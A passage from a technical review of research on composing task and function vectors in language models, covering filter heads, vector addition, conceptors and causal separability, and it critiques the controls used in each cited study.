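*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on selection. It studies how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finds, for example, the fruit in a list. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and the matches determine where it reads. The researchers took the queries of 79 "filter heads" from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list in 86% of cases, compared with only 0.2% when they replaced the queries of 79 function-vector heads instead. Disabling the filter heads reduced accuracy on the task to 22.5%, while disabling random heads left it at 99.6%.

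So the model has heads that specialise in selection, and they are different from the heads that make up function vectors. Function vectors can still contain information about which word to choose. The First-Copy and Last-Copy vectors use the same heads, so those heads' outputs must differ between "first" and "last". Plausibly, the function vector specifies the selection and other heads carry it out, which would match the earlier finding that function vectors trigger tasks rather than perform them.

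The fit with the parallelogram is loose, however, because filter heads select by meaning and are almost insensitive to position, while Todd and colleagues' tasks select by position. SelectFirst and SelectLast are the closest tasks in the filter-head experiments, and their queries worked within a task but transferred poorly to others. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the selection criterion in these tasks may be entangled with other task information, so the two may not separate cleanly.

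They also added the "fruit" and "vehicle" queries together, which made the model choose items that were either a fruit or a vehicle, with a score of 65%. If positions behave the same way, a plain sum that contains both "first" and "last" would direct the model to both ends of the list, which is another reason to subtract First-Copy.

Another of their findings may explain why prompting does so much better than vectors on translation in all three of Todd and colleagues' models. When the question came before the list, replacing the queries had almost no effect, because the model had already marked the matching items as it read them. A vector added at the last token comes too late to affect how the model reads the list. Ten examples at the start of a prompt show the task before the list, so the model could begin translating each word as it reads. Neither paper tested this explanation for translation.

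### Evidence from newer models

Studies of models newer than GPT-J and Llama 2 have tested the parts of the formula and some related sums. These studies provide weaker evidence than a repeat of the experiment would.

Transformation vectors can be strong in some models. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, Nadaf found that single vectors reached 100% on past tense and plurals and 92% on English to Spanish, although his prompts name the task. Which tasks have weak vectors varies by model. In a Mistral base model, past tense also reached 100%, but capitalisation reached only 6%. The parallelogram might therefore fail on different tasks in these models than it did in GPT-J.

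Selection alone has also worked in a 2025 model, Qwen3-4B. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted vectors for picking the negation word out of a sentence. These scored about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on sentences that the models handled correctly when given examples. But the only possible answers were "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector could do well partly by making those words more likely. Vectors for identifying which part of the sentence the negation applies to scored between 0% and 50%. Selection by a more complicated rule may therefore be hard to put into one vector, even without a transformation.

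Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, combined vectors in models up to Llama 3.1 8B. They started with function vectors for 118 relations between words and improved each by training it on word pairs, in some cases only about 20. To solve an analogy such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", they weighted each vector by how well it predicted "scent" from "nose", then added the weighted sum to the model. They report marked improvements on difficult analogies. But a trained transformation adjusts the weights, which no longer have to add up to one, so a shared component could count more or less than once. The sum also approximates one new relation from many known ones, whereas the parallelogram requires the model to carry out two separate steps.

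*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to the original formula. It reports that additive analogies between learned parameter vectors can produce new functions. But those vectors describe a network's weights, so the result doesn't show that a newer language model's activations combine in the same way.

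## Adding two transformations of a word: translation, antonyms and capital letters

Choosing a word and changing it are different operations, so adding their vectors may cause little interference. Translation and antonyms are harder to combine because both change the word. If a researcher adds an antonym vector and a French translation vector while the model processes "big", the correct answer is "petit". A model that answers "small" has only found the opposite, and one that answers "grand" has only translated.

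The order of translation and antonym doesn't matter here, since "petit" is both the French for "small" and the opposite of "grand". Addition doesn't depend on order either, so a plain sum of the two task vectors could still work.

### French and German opposites

*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* reports this experiment for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers. The researchers didn't extract their vectors from activations. For each task, they took ten word pairs and searched for the vector $\Delta$ that made the right answers most probable:

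$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} -\log p_\Delta(t_i \mid s_i) + \gamma\|\Delta\|_1 + \lambda\sum_{h=1}^{32}\|\Delta_h\|_2$$

Here $s_i$ is a word, $t_i$ is the right answer, and $p_\Delta$ is the model's output probability with $\Delta$ added at the last token in layer 4. The vector has 4,096 entries, far more than ten examples can determine, so the formula includes two penalties. The $\gamma$ term pushes individual entries towards zero. The $\lambda$ term does the same to whole blocks $\Delta_h$, one for each attention head in the layer. With both penalties, English-to-French accuracy rose from 50.4% to 79.5%.

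The researchers then added pairs of these vectors. For comparison, they trained a direct vector on ten examples of each composite task.

| Composite task | Plain sum | Direct vector | Product of single-task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32.4% | 55.1% | 40.9% |
| German antonym | 23.7% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
| French synonym | 64.4% | 76.8% | 27.7% |
| German synonym | 60.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% |

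A prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key. The last column multiplies the two vectors' accuracies when each is used alone: 79.5% for French, 62.0% for German, 51.4% for antonyms and 34.9% for synonyms. This product is a rough estimate of the combined accuracy if success at one task were independent of success at the other.

The antonym results are the best evidence that a sum of two vectors can apply both transformations. Neither vector alone should turn "big" into "petit", yet the sum produced the correct antonym for about a third of the words in French and a quarter in German. The paper describes the sums as "competitive" with the direct vectors, which is generous for antonyms, where the sums reached 59% of the direct vector's accuracy in French and 43% in German.

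It is harder to say whether the two vectors interfere. Both antonym sums fall about eight points short of the product. The French shortfall could be noise, since the paper gives a margin of ±14.0 points, but the German margin is only ±4.6 points. Both direct vectors scored above the product, and even above the antonym vector working in English, so the product isn't a ceiling. This may be partly because different acceptable answers in English can share one translation. A model that answers "little" when the key has "small" is marked wrong in English, but "petit" is right for both.

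GPT-4 also judged the answers, since a word can have several opposites. By this measure the French antonym sum scored much higher (73.1%, against 89.6% for the direct vector), but the German one still scored poorly (31.2% against 72.4%). The paper's appendix gives GPT-4's instructions only for the four single tasks, so it is unclear what GPT-4 checked in the composite ones. GPT-4 also accepted only 76.8% of the plain French translations, although 79.5% matched the answer key, so it probably rejected some correct answers. Exact match is the safer measure, although it is stricter.

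The paper has no usable prompted baseline. It reports an exact match of 0.0% on English to French with ten examples in the prompt, lower than the 6.9% with no examples. This is hard to believe, because the older and smaller GPT-J scored 45% on the harder task of translating the last word of a list. The most likely cause is a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Two of the paper's other tables also contain identical rows under different labels. The scores for Mistral 7B match those for a fine-tuning method called IA³, and the scores for Gemma 2 2B match those for another method, soft prompts. These problems don't directly affect the comparison between sums and direct vectors, but they are a reason to want a replication.

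### Why synonyms need a translation-only control

The synonym sums look far more successful than the antonym sums, which is surprising because the synonym vector alone reached only 34.9%. The sum reached 64.4% in French, so adding a second task seems to have made the first one easier.

A simpler explanation is that the model only translated. "Big" and its synonym "large" can both be translated as "grand" in French, so a model asked for the French for a synonym of "big" can answer correctly even if it ignores the synonym step. The same happens in German, where both words can become "groß".

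The scores fit this explanation. The German vector alone got 62.0% on plain translation, and the German synonym sum got 60.1%. In French, the sum scored 15 points below the translation vector, as might happen if some synonyms have a different translation. These scores don't prove that the synonym vector had no effect, because the composite tasks have a different answer key. Applying the French vector alone to the synonym test and scoring it against the composite key would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

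A sum that comes close to the direct vector might be doing well at only one of the two tasks. The direct vector's ten training examples would include many answers that are also translations of the original word, so the easiest way to fit them may be to learn plain translation.

This problem affects antonyms much less, because the translation of a word is almost never the translation of its opposite. A minor weakness is that an antonym vector could get some items right without any translation. For example, the opposite of "possible" is "impossible" in both English and French. Testing the antonym vector alone would show how many items are like this.

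### What an average vector leaves out

French antonyms are also one of three composite tasks that Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested on GPT-J. Their vectors are plain layer averages, like the ones Todd and colleagues tried first, taken over 100 prompts per task. To combine two tasks, they averaged the two vectors and multiplied the result by a strength $\beta$:

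$$h' = h + \beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2)$$

Multiplying the average of the two vectors by $\beta = 2$ gives their plain sum, so using the average is less restrictive than it seems. Single vectors in GPT-J could reach their best accuracy at $\beta = 2$. In the average, each vector has that strength at $\beta = 4$, which is within the range of 0.5 to 5 that Postmus and Abreu searched.

The bigger problem is that an average of activations contains much more than the task. Most of a model's activations share a large offset $\mu$ from zero in one direction. As with the shared component in the list-of-words experiment, adding two vectors counts the offset twice, and averaging them halves both tasks. Changing $\beta$ can't fix this, because $\beta$ scales the offset and the tasks together.

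Mean-centering removes the offset before the vector is used. Postmus and Abreu estimated $\mu$ by averaging the activations over 200 texts from an open version of GPT-2's training data, and subtracted it from each vector. The table shows their results for single tasks in GPT-J, each at its best layer and strength, including results for their main proposal, the conceptor.

| Task | Average vector | Mean-centred vector | Conceptor | Mean-centred conceptor |
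|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalise first letter | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Mean-centering nearly doubled the vectors' accuracy on capital cities and French translation, and raised it by 11 points on antonyms. It made little difference on capitalisation, where the vectors already worked. Postmus and Abreu report these gains only for single tasks, and a sum of two vectors has twice as much offset to remove. Subtracting $\mu$ may also not remove the whole offset, because ordinary texts don't share the word-pair format of the prompts.

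### Conceptors and the AND operation

A vector describes a task as a single point, the average activation. A conceptor is a matrix that also describes how the activations spread out around zero, including which directions they use most. If $X$ holds the activations from $n$ prompts, one per row, the conceptor is the matrix $C$ that changes those activations as little as possible while staying small itself:

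$$\min_C\ \frac{1}{n}\|X - XC\|_F^2 + \alpha^{-2}\|C\|_F^2$$

The solution is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^T X}{n}$$

The constant $\alpha$, called the aperture, controls how much of an activation the conceptor matrix keeps. In a direction where the activations have an average squared size of $\lambda$, it keeps a fraction $\lambda / (\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a setting that Postmus and Abreu found worked well throughout, $\alpha^{-2}$ is 100. The conceptor then keeps 90% of the part of an activation that lies along a direction with $\lambda = 900$, and about 1% along a direction with $\lambda = 1$.

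To steer the model, they multiply the residual stream by this matrix instead of adding anything to it:

$$h' = \beta\, C h$$

The conceptor is a soft projection that pulls the activation towards the region that the task's activations occupy. An ordinary projection keeps some directions completely and removes the rest. In GPT-J, the conceptor has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a vector.

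Conceptors have their own version of logic. OR pools the data by adding the two matrices $R_1$ and $R_2$, and NOT replaces $C$ with $I - C$. AND follows from these two, in the same way that "both" means "not (not the first or not the second)":

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

If two conceptors each keep 90% of a direction, combining them with AND keeps about 82% of it. If one keeps 90% and the other 1%, AND keeps only about 1%. AND therefore retains the directions that both tasks use. Like a plain sum, it gives the same result in either order.

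AND isn't obviously the right operation for a composite task. Postmus and Abreu don't explain why keeping the overlap between two tasks should make the model perform both. If only the translation prompts use a direction that makes the model answer in French, AND would almost remove it. The formula also requires both matrices to have inverses, and a matrix computed from 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions has none. If the composite experiments used 100 prompts per task like the others, the code must have worked around this.

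The conceptors combined with AND did better than the averaged vectors. They also beat the direct vector on French antonyms, the only one of the three composite tasks for which the paper claims this. Conceptors computed directly from the composite tasks did better than direct vectors on all three.

This clearly shows that averaging two vectors loses something GPT-J can use, but it is weaker evidence about AND. Conceptors were already much better at each task separately. If success at the two tasks were independent, the single-task scores would predict about 31% on French antonyms for conceptors (59.0% × 52.1%) and 4% for average vectors (18.9% × 20.5%). An advantage on the composite task could therefore come entirely from conceptors' higher single-task scores. Comparing each combined method with its own direct version would be a better test of the combination.

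The averaged vectors were also a weak baseline. Todd and colleagues' function vectors did much better on both tasks in the same model, GPT-J, though only on words that it gets right when given examples. The averaged vectors' poor results therefore don't show that function vectors for these tasks can't be added.

### Sums of visual attributes, with a random control

Neither of these experiments includes a control that replaces one of the two vectors with an unrelated one. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) include this control in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, which uses models that take an image and text together and vectors for attributes such as shape, colour and material.

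They extracted each vector from three examples, much as Hendel and colleagues did, then added it to the same layer while the model processed a new image and query without examples. In the paper's illustration, the query might be "cube" for the single task and "red cube" for the combined task, and the answer is "yes" or "no".

The results below are for IDEFICS-8B, the model in which addition worked best. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA contains photographs. Each random sum adds two randomly chosen attribute vectors.

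| Images and attributes | Three examples | Direct vector | Plain sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colour and material | 92% | 72% | 90% | 22% |
| CLEVR, shape and colour | 83% | 97% | 76% | 41% |
| CLEVR, shape and material | 76% | 70% | 71% | 40% |
| GQA, colour and material | 69% | 60% | 62% | 21% |
| GQA, shape and colour | 74% | 65% | 69% | 21% |
| GQA, shape and material | 71% | 62% | 64% | 37% |

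Across all ten pairs of CLEVR attributes, which also include size and position, the sum averaged 67%, the direct vector 69% and the random sum 39%. The random sums consist of real task vectors from the same kind of prompt, so they should carry the same answer format. The choice of attributes in the sum therefore matters in this model.

Some sums of three vectors also worked. The sum for colour, size and material scored 96%, compared with 86% for the direct vector and 58% for a random sum. But the sum for shape, colour and position scored only 52%, compared with 77% for the direct vector.

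Addition broke down in the other two models on CLEVR. Averages over the five pairs of attributes that Shi and colleagues tested in all three models show how large the difference is:

| Model | Three examples | Direct vector | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 64% | 21% |

Qwen2-VL's direct vectors did better than three examples in the prompt, so its failure comes from the addition. LLaVA's direct vector scored only 10–12% on three of the five pairs, so a single vector was inadequate there even without addition. On the two pairs involving position, its direct vector matched the prompt (81% and 95%), but the sum scored 22% and 27%.

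On GQA, the sums worked about as well as the direct vectors in all three models, with averages of 60–65%. Their success therefore depends on the images as well as the model. But Shi and colleagues report results for random sums only in IDEFICS-8B, so we can't tell how much of the GQA accuracy in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL depends on adding the right attributes. The CLEVR results don't fully support the paper's general claim that task vectors in these models are additive.

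Even for IDEFICS-8B, the paper doesn't report how well a single attribute vector does on a query with two attributes, a control that the synonym experiment also lacked. If the query is "red cube" and the object is a blue cube, a model that checks only the colour correctly answers "no". It makes a mistake only when the colour matches and the shape doesn't. Unlike the answer "petit", a correct "yes" or "no" therefore doesn't show that the model performed both tasks.

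Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the direct vector. In IDEFICS-8B it was 0.74–0.83, depending on the layer, but with a random sum it was still 0.62–0.71, so most of the similarity does not come from the particular attributes. It was higher in LLaVA (0.86–0.90), where the sums failed on CLEVR, so cosine similarity is a poor predictor of whether a sum will work.

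The paper's other internal evidence has a similar weakness. Seven of the ten attention heads most affected by the sum were also among the ten most affected by the direct vector, but the paper doesn't give the overlap for a random sum. Activations for a word such as "red" had a similarity near 0.9 between single-attribute and two-attribute prompts, compared with 0.3 for different words. But the same word would probably have similar activations in two similar prompts whether or not task vectors add.

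### Translation plus uppercase

Turning "cat" into "CHAT" seems easier than finding a word's French antonym, because translation determines which word to output and capitalisation determines only its letter case. But neither *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* nor Postmus and Abreu report how often adding a French vector to an uppercase vector produces the right word. The first paper has no capitalisation task. Postmus and Abreu's task capitalises only the first letter, so combining it with French translation would test for "Chat", not "CHAT".

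The closest evidence on vectors comes from testing each task separately. In GPT-J, Postmus and Abreu's mean-centred vectors reached 95% on capitalising the first letter and 34% on translating into French. If the two vectors didn't affect each other, their sum would give the capitalised translation for about a third of words. That low score would be almost entirely due to the weakness of the French vector, not to interference. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, capitalisation combined well with choosing the last word of a list, but that other task left the word unchanged.

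Xu, Shi and Liang ran the closest test for words written entirely in capitals, but they used prompts instead of task vectors. Llama 2 70B often failed to capitalise and swap two words unless the examples in its prompt showed both tasks together. We don't yet know whether task vectors have the same problem, and translation is harder to combine with capitalisation than swapping is.

There are two reasons to expect the translation and capital-letter vectors to interfere. An uppercase word often splits into different tokens from its lowercase form, so the two vectors may raise the probability of different first tokens. Each vector may also carry an unwanted pattern from its examples, since pairs like "cat → chat" show lowercase output as well as French, and pairs like "cat → CAT" show the word staying the same as well as capitals. Each vector would then partly counteract the other when they are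 added.

The subtraction from the list-of-words experiment suggests a remedy. Take a third vector from examples that simply copy the word, such as "cat → cat", and subtract it:

$$v_{\text{French}} + v_{\text{uppercase}} - v_{\text{copy}}$$

If the parts are separable, the copy vector contains exactly the two unwanted instructions, to keep the word and to keep it in lowercase, so subtracting it leaves the instructions to translate into French and to capitalize. Replacing the uppercase vector with an antonym vector in the same formula would give French antonyms. None of the experiments on French antonyms subtracts a copy vector, so their results may understate what arithmetic on these vectors can do. But this kind of subtraction did poorly when GPT-J had to translate the last word of a list, so it might not help.

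The choice of words matters in such a test because some words, such as "table" and "orange", have the same spelling in English and French. An uppercase vector alone would turn these into "TABLE" and "ORANGE", which would count as correct even without any translation.

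## Task pairs that compete for the same part of the output

Translating "cat" into French and writing it in capitals ought to combine well, because translation determines the output's language and capitalisation determines its letter case. This suggests that, in general, two tasks combine when they determine different aspects of the output and conflict when they determine the same one. Translating into French conflicts with translating into German because both determine the language, and very few words are both French and German.

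A researcher could use this rule to choose pairs of tasks before extracting any vectors, but the word "aspect" is vague. Finding an antonym and finding a synonym both determine the meaning of the output word, though they might seem to control different aspects of it. A formal definition helps with cases like this.

### Causal separability

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same. Each concept in their theory has two values, such as English and French, or male and female. Let $Y(w, z)$ be the word that has value $w$ for one concept and $z$ for the other. The two concepts are causally separable if $Y(w, z)$ is well defined for every combination of values. Language and gender pass this test:

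| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

You can change either concept here while keeping the other fixed. That isn't possible with English-to-French and English-to-Russian, because the same output word can't be both French and Russian.

So far this only describes which answers exist. To connect it to vectors, Park and colleagues use the last step of the model, which compares the final state $h$ with an output vector $u_y$ for each token $y$:

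$$P(y) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y)$$

If changing a word's gender always moves its output vector in the same direction, whether from "king" to "queen" or from "roi" to "reine", and the same is true of changing its language, then a vector $d_{\text{gender}}$ that changes only gender must be perpendicular to the language direction, so that $d_{\text{gender}} \cdot (u_{\text{reine}} - u_{\text{queen}}) = 0$.

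Their theorem is about adding one vector, but it extends easily to a sum. If we add the gender vector with strength $a$ and the language vector with strength $b$, the log-odds of "reine" against "queen" become

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{reine}} - u_{\text{queen}}) + b\, d_{\text{language}} \cdot (u_{\text{reine}} - u_{\text{queen}})$$

The gender vector cancels out, so it doesn't affect the choice of language. Likewise, the language vector doesn't affect the choice between "reine" and "roi". If both vectors are strong enough, "reine" becomes the most probable of the four words. When the two vectors are for French and Russian, no word satisfies both tasks.

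This argument applies only to the final state. Park and colleagues say they don't address the intermediate layers, where task vectors work. Antonyms don't fit the theory either, because no fixed direction can turn every word into its opposite. French antonyms still satisfy the definition, since "big", "small", "grand" and "petit" fill all four places in the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their vectors will add.

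### How well separability holds in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested their theory with 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. They estimated each concept's direction from pairs of words, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender and "always" and "Always" for letter case. They took six sentence openings that should continue with "king", including "Long live the", and added one concept's vector at a time to the final state. The gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

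Gender and letter case aren't perfectly separated. For "Long live the", the model's top word was "king" without a vector, "Queen" with a weak gender vector and "queen" with a stronger one. If the two were fully separate, the strength of the gender vector wouldn't affect whether "Queen" or "queen" ranked higher. The experiment also never adds two concept vectors together, so it gives only indirect evidence about sums.

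Park and colleagues also found that most of their concept directions were nearly perpendicular, using a measure of angle that accounts for how the output vectors are spread out. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that this happens practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Some of this is expected in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable. The French and German tasks would conflict even if their directions were perpendicular.

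### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer "cat" in four ways and gives each answer a score. A French vector adds 4 to the score of each French answer, and a capitals vector adds 4 to the score of each answer in capitals. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

| Output | Starting score | French vector | Capitals vector | Final score | Probability |
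|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1% |
| CAT | 0 | 0 | +4 | 4 | 5% |
| chat | 0 | +4 | 0 | 4 | 5% |
| CHAT | −1 | +4 | +4 | 7 | 90% |

"CHAT" starts at 4% and reaches only 24% with either vector alone. It wins when the model has both vectors because it is the only answer that gains from both. Now replace the capitals vector with a German one:

| Output | Starting score | French vector | German vector | Final score | Probability |
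|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| chat | 0 | +4 | 0 | 4 | 47% |
| Katze | 0 | 0 | +4 | 4 | 47% |

Each vector changes the scores exactly as it would alone. The two vectors conflict only because no answer gains from both. Stronger vectors don't help, since adding 8 instead of 4 gives "chat" and "Katze" about 50% each.

A conflict may look like the failure of one vector. If the French vector adds 5 and the German vector adds 4, "chat" gets a probability of 71% and "Katze" 26%. A model that always outputs its most probable answer would then produce "chat" every time, as if the German vector had no effect.

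Separable tasks can fail in this example too. If "CHAT" starts at −6 because the model rarely writes French in capitals, it ends up at 6%, while "CAT" and "chat" get 44% each. This looks just like a conflict, except that stronger vectors help. If each adds 8, "CHAT" rises to 79%. Strengthening both vectors could therefore help distinguish a true conflict from a rare combination, until the vectors become strong enough to make the output incoherent.

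### Averaging two conflicting task vectors

Xiong and colleagues inserted weighted averages of task vectors into Llama 3 8B. Their experiments test the rule because the two tasks in each pair should conflict. Copying the first number and copying the second require the model to output different numbers, while writing a number in German words and in Italian words require different languages.

Each vector came from 100 prompts with 60 examples each and used the layer where it worked best, which was layer 14 for copying and layer 19 for translation. The results fit the rule. Changing the weight $\lambda$ on the first vector changed how the model divided its probability between two answers that it couldn't combine.

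For comparison, Xiong and colleagues mixed examples of both tasks in prompts, with $\lambda$ as the share of examples from the first task. The averaged vectors produced more irrelevant outputs than these prompts did, and the output probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely.

One possible reason is that averaging weakens both tasks. In the invented French and German example, an equal average would add only 2 to each translation's score, so "cat", "chat" and "Katze" would each get a third of the probability. Either vector alone leaves "cat" with 12%, so a true mixture of their outputs would too.

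This can't be the full explanation, though. Xiong and colleagues found that prompts that mix two tasks also produce states roughly on the line between the two task vectors, at least when they projected the states onto two dimensions. If a position on that line weakens both tasks, mixed prompts should weaken them too. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging task vectors can produce a mixture of tasks but doesn't fully explain how models produce one from a prompt.

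Models also divide their probability among answers when a prompt contains examples of several conflicting tasks, even without any intervention on the activations. On one prompt with 20 examples each of addition answered in numerals, English, French and Spanish, Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. A small GPT-2 model was trained on prompts that each contained only one task. When half the examples in a prompt copied the second character of a string and half copied the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

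The conflict seems to persist in larger models. In the Qwen 1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models divided their probability between the tasks in closer proportion to the mix of examples in the prompt.

### Antonyms against synonyms

The antonym and synonym tasks both determine the meaning of the output word, so the rule predicts a conflict. No study covered here adds the two vectors, but Todd and colleagues ran a similar test by adding GPT-J's antonym vector while the model completed sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The model produced the antonym within five tokens for 53% of words, compared with 2% without the vector. With the vector added, the figure was 46–68% in four other templates that didn't mention synonyms.

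The explicit request for a synonym therefore seems to have done little to weaken the antonym vector's effect. As the rule predicts, one task displaced the other, although only the antonym task came from a vector. We can't tell how often the model gave a synonym for the remaining words.

Whether this pair conflicts also depends on whether one word must satisfy both tasks or the tasks are chained. No word is both a synonym and an antonym of "hot" in the same sense. But the tasks can be chained, since a synonym of "hot" is "boiling" and an antonym of "boiling" is "freezing". Because "freezing" is also an antonym of "hot", a model that ignored the synonym vector could still score well on the chain.

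For the word "link" in the same sentence, GPT-J normally gives "connection" or "relation". With the French vector added, it wrote "lien", which is French for "link" itself, and continued in French. Language and meaning are separable, so by the rule the output should have been a French synonym such as "connexion". This is only one example, but it shows that one task can be lost even when the two don't compete for the same part of the output.

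### Letter case and the first token

The rule treats language and letter case as properties of a whole word, but a model writes one token at a time. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "chat" as one token but splits "CHAT" into "CH" and "AT". The correct first token is then "CH", which could also begin "CHEESE" or "CHIEN". The French vector may raise only the probability of "chat", and the capitals vector only that of "CAT". Neither vector would then raise the probability of the token that the combined answer needs, even though translation and capitalisation are separable.

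In their list experiments, Todd and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token matched. That method would miss some of these failures, because "CHEESE" would pass. A fair test has to check the whole word. It may also have to add the vectors again at each new token, as they did when they tested ordinary sentences.

Park and colleagues avoided the problem by using only words that are single tokens in Llama 2. They excluded "princess", for example, because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Their letter-case concept also changes only the first letter. Their results therefore provide little evidence about words written entirely in capitals.

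Even among single tokens, letter case and language weren't fully independent. The capitalisation direction overlapped with the English–French, French–German and German–Spanish directions, but not with French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns and English capitalises proper nouns. One of their English–French pairs is "April" and "avril", which changes the letter case as well as the language. A French vector made from examples like this would work against a capitals vector.

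### Why separable pairs can still fail

Limited space inside the model is another possible cause. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts that a model has to represent in two dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so changing one concept must affect at least one of the others. Likewise, a state with 4,096 entries has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model may need to represent more concepts than that. This is consistent with the finding that most directions are nearly perpendicular, since even a small overlap causes some interference. But the limit on perpendicular directions doesn't establish whether any two particular tasks overlap enough to matter.

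*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) measured such side effects in Pythia-70M, a very small model. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to find features for known concepts. It then steered the model with one concept at a time and measured the effect on the others using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. Steering with a concept strengthened that concept but also significantly affected concepts that should have been independent. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models or to task vectors.

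Models may also do only one of two separable tasks. Finding the opposites of two words and swapping the words' order are separable, but models in Liu and colleagues' experiments with prompts often did only one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model matches the query to one kind of example in the prompt, with a probability proportional to the number of examples of that kind. If task vectors work in a similar way, adding two of them could produce a mixture of the two tasks' separate answers even when a single answer could satisfy both.

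Differences between models are harder to explain with the rule. The combination of choosing the last word of a list and finding its antonym almost never worked in GPT-J, but worked nearly half the time in Llama 2 70B. The tasks are equally separable in both models, so the difference must come from the models or their vectors. A rule based only on the tasks can at best predict which combinations are possible.

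### Properties of the output or of the question?

The colour and material vectors in Shi and colleagues' image experiments don't fit clearly into either category. Colour and material are different properties of an object, but both tasks determine the same "yes" or "no" answer, so the rule, taken literally, predicts a conflict. The sum still worked well in IDEFICS-8B, but this may be partly because checking only one property often gives the right answer.

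Opinion surveys raise the same problem. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* trained separate vectors to make a model's survey answers resemble those of particular groups, including political moderates, people from the Northeast, and people with incomes above $100,000 or below $30,000. One person can be a moderate from the Northeast but can't belong to both income groups. All four vectors change the same output, the probabilities of the survey answers. The paper doesn't add any of them together.

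These cases suggest broadening the rule so that two tasks are compatible if some output satisfies both. "Yes" can be correct for colour and material at once, and some set of opinions can be typical of moderates in the Northeast. The broader rule covers more cases, but to apply it, a researcher must first know what the correct combined output would be.

### The evidence by pair

The table applies the original rule, based on output aspects, to the pairs discussed so far and two more from Khandelwal and Pavlick's list. The first turns "one hundred and forty-eight" into 296, so one task changes the number's value and the other changes its notation. The second adds 10 and then doubles, so both tasks change the value. "Untested" means that none of the studies covered here reports a result for the combined vectors.

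| Pair of tasks | Prediction | Measured result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last country, name its capital | Combine | 60% in GPT-J, 94% in Llama 2 70B | Todd and colleagues |
| Choose the last word, find its antonym | Combine | 7% in GPT-J, 47% in Llama 2 70B | Todd and colleagues |
| Choose the last word, translate into French | Combine | 6% in GPT-J, 17% in Llama 2 70B | Todd and colleagues |
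| French, antonym | Combine | 32% in Llama 3 8B | *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* |
| German, antonym | Combine | 24% in Llama 3 8B | *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* |
| French, synonym | Combine | 64% in Llama 3 8B, possibly from translation alone | *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* |
| Gender, capital first letter | Combine | Gender vector has little effect on letter case in Llama 2 7B; sum untested | Park and colleagues |
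| French, all capitals | Combine | Untested | |
| Double a number, write it in digits | Combine | Untested | |
| Colour, material | Unclear | 90% on computer-generated scenes in IDEFICS-8B | Shi and colleagues |
| Copy the first number, copy the second | Conflict | Probability moves between the answers in Llama 3 8B | Xiong and colleagues |
| German, Italian | Conflict | Usually the top two answers in Llama 3 8B, with many irrelevant outputs | Xiong and colleagues |
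| Past tense, "-ing" form | Conflict | Vector's task replaces the prompt's in 95% of cases; sum untested | Hendel and colleagues |
| Antonym, synonym | Conflict | Antonym vector overrides a request for a synonym for 53% of words in GPT-J; sum untested | Todd and colleagues |
| Add 10, double | Conflict | Untested | |

The rule looks most accurate for the pairs that should conflict, but this is weak support for it. Almost no number has the same name in German and Italian, so one answer could almost never satisfy both tasks, whatever the model did. The pairs that should combine are more informative, and their accuracy ranges from 6% to 94%.

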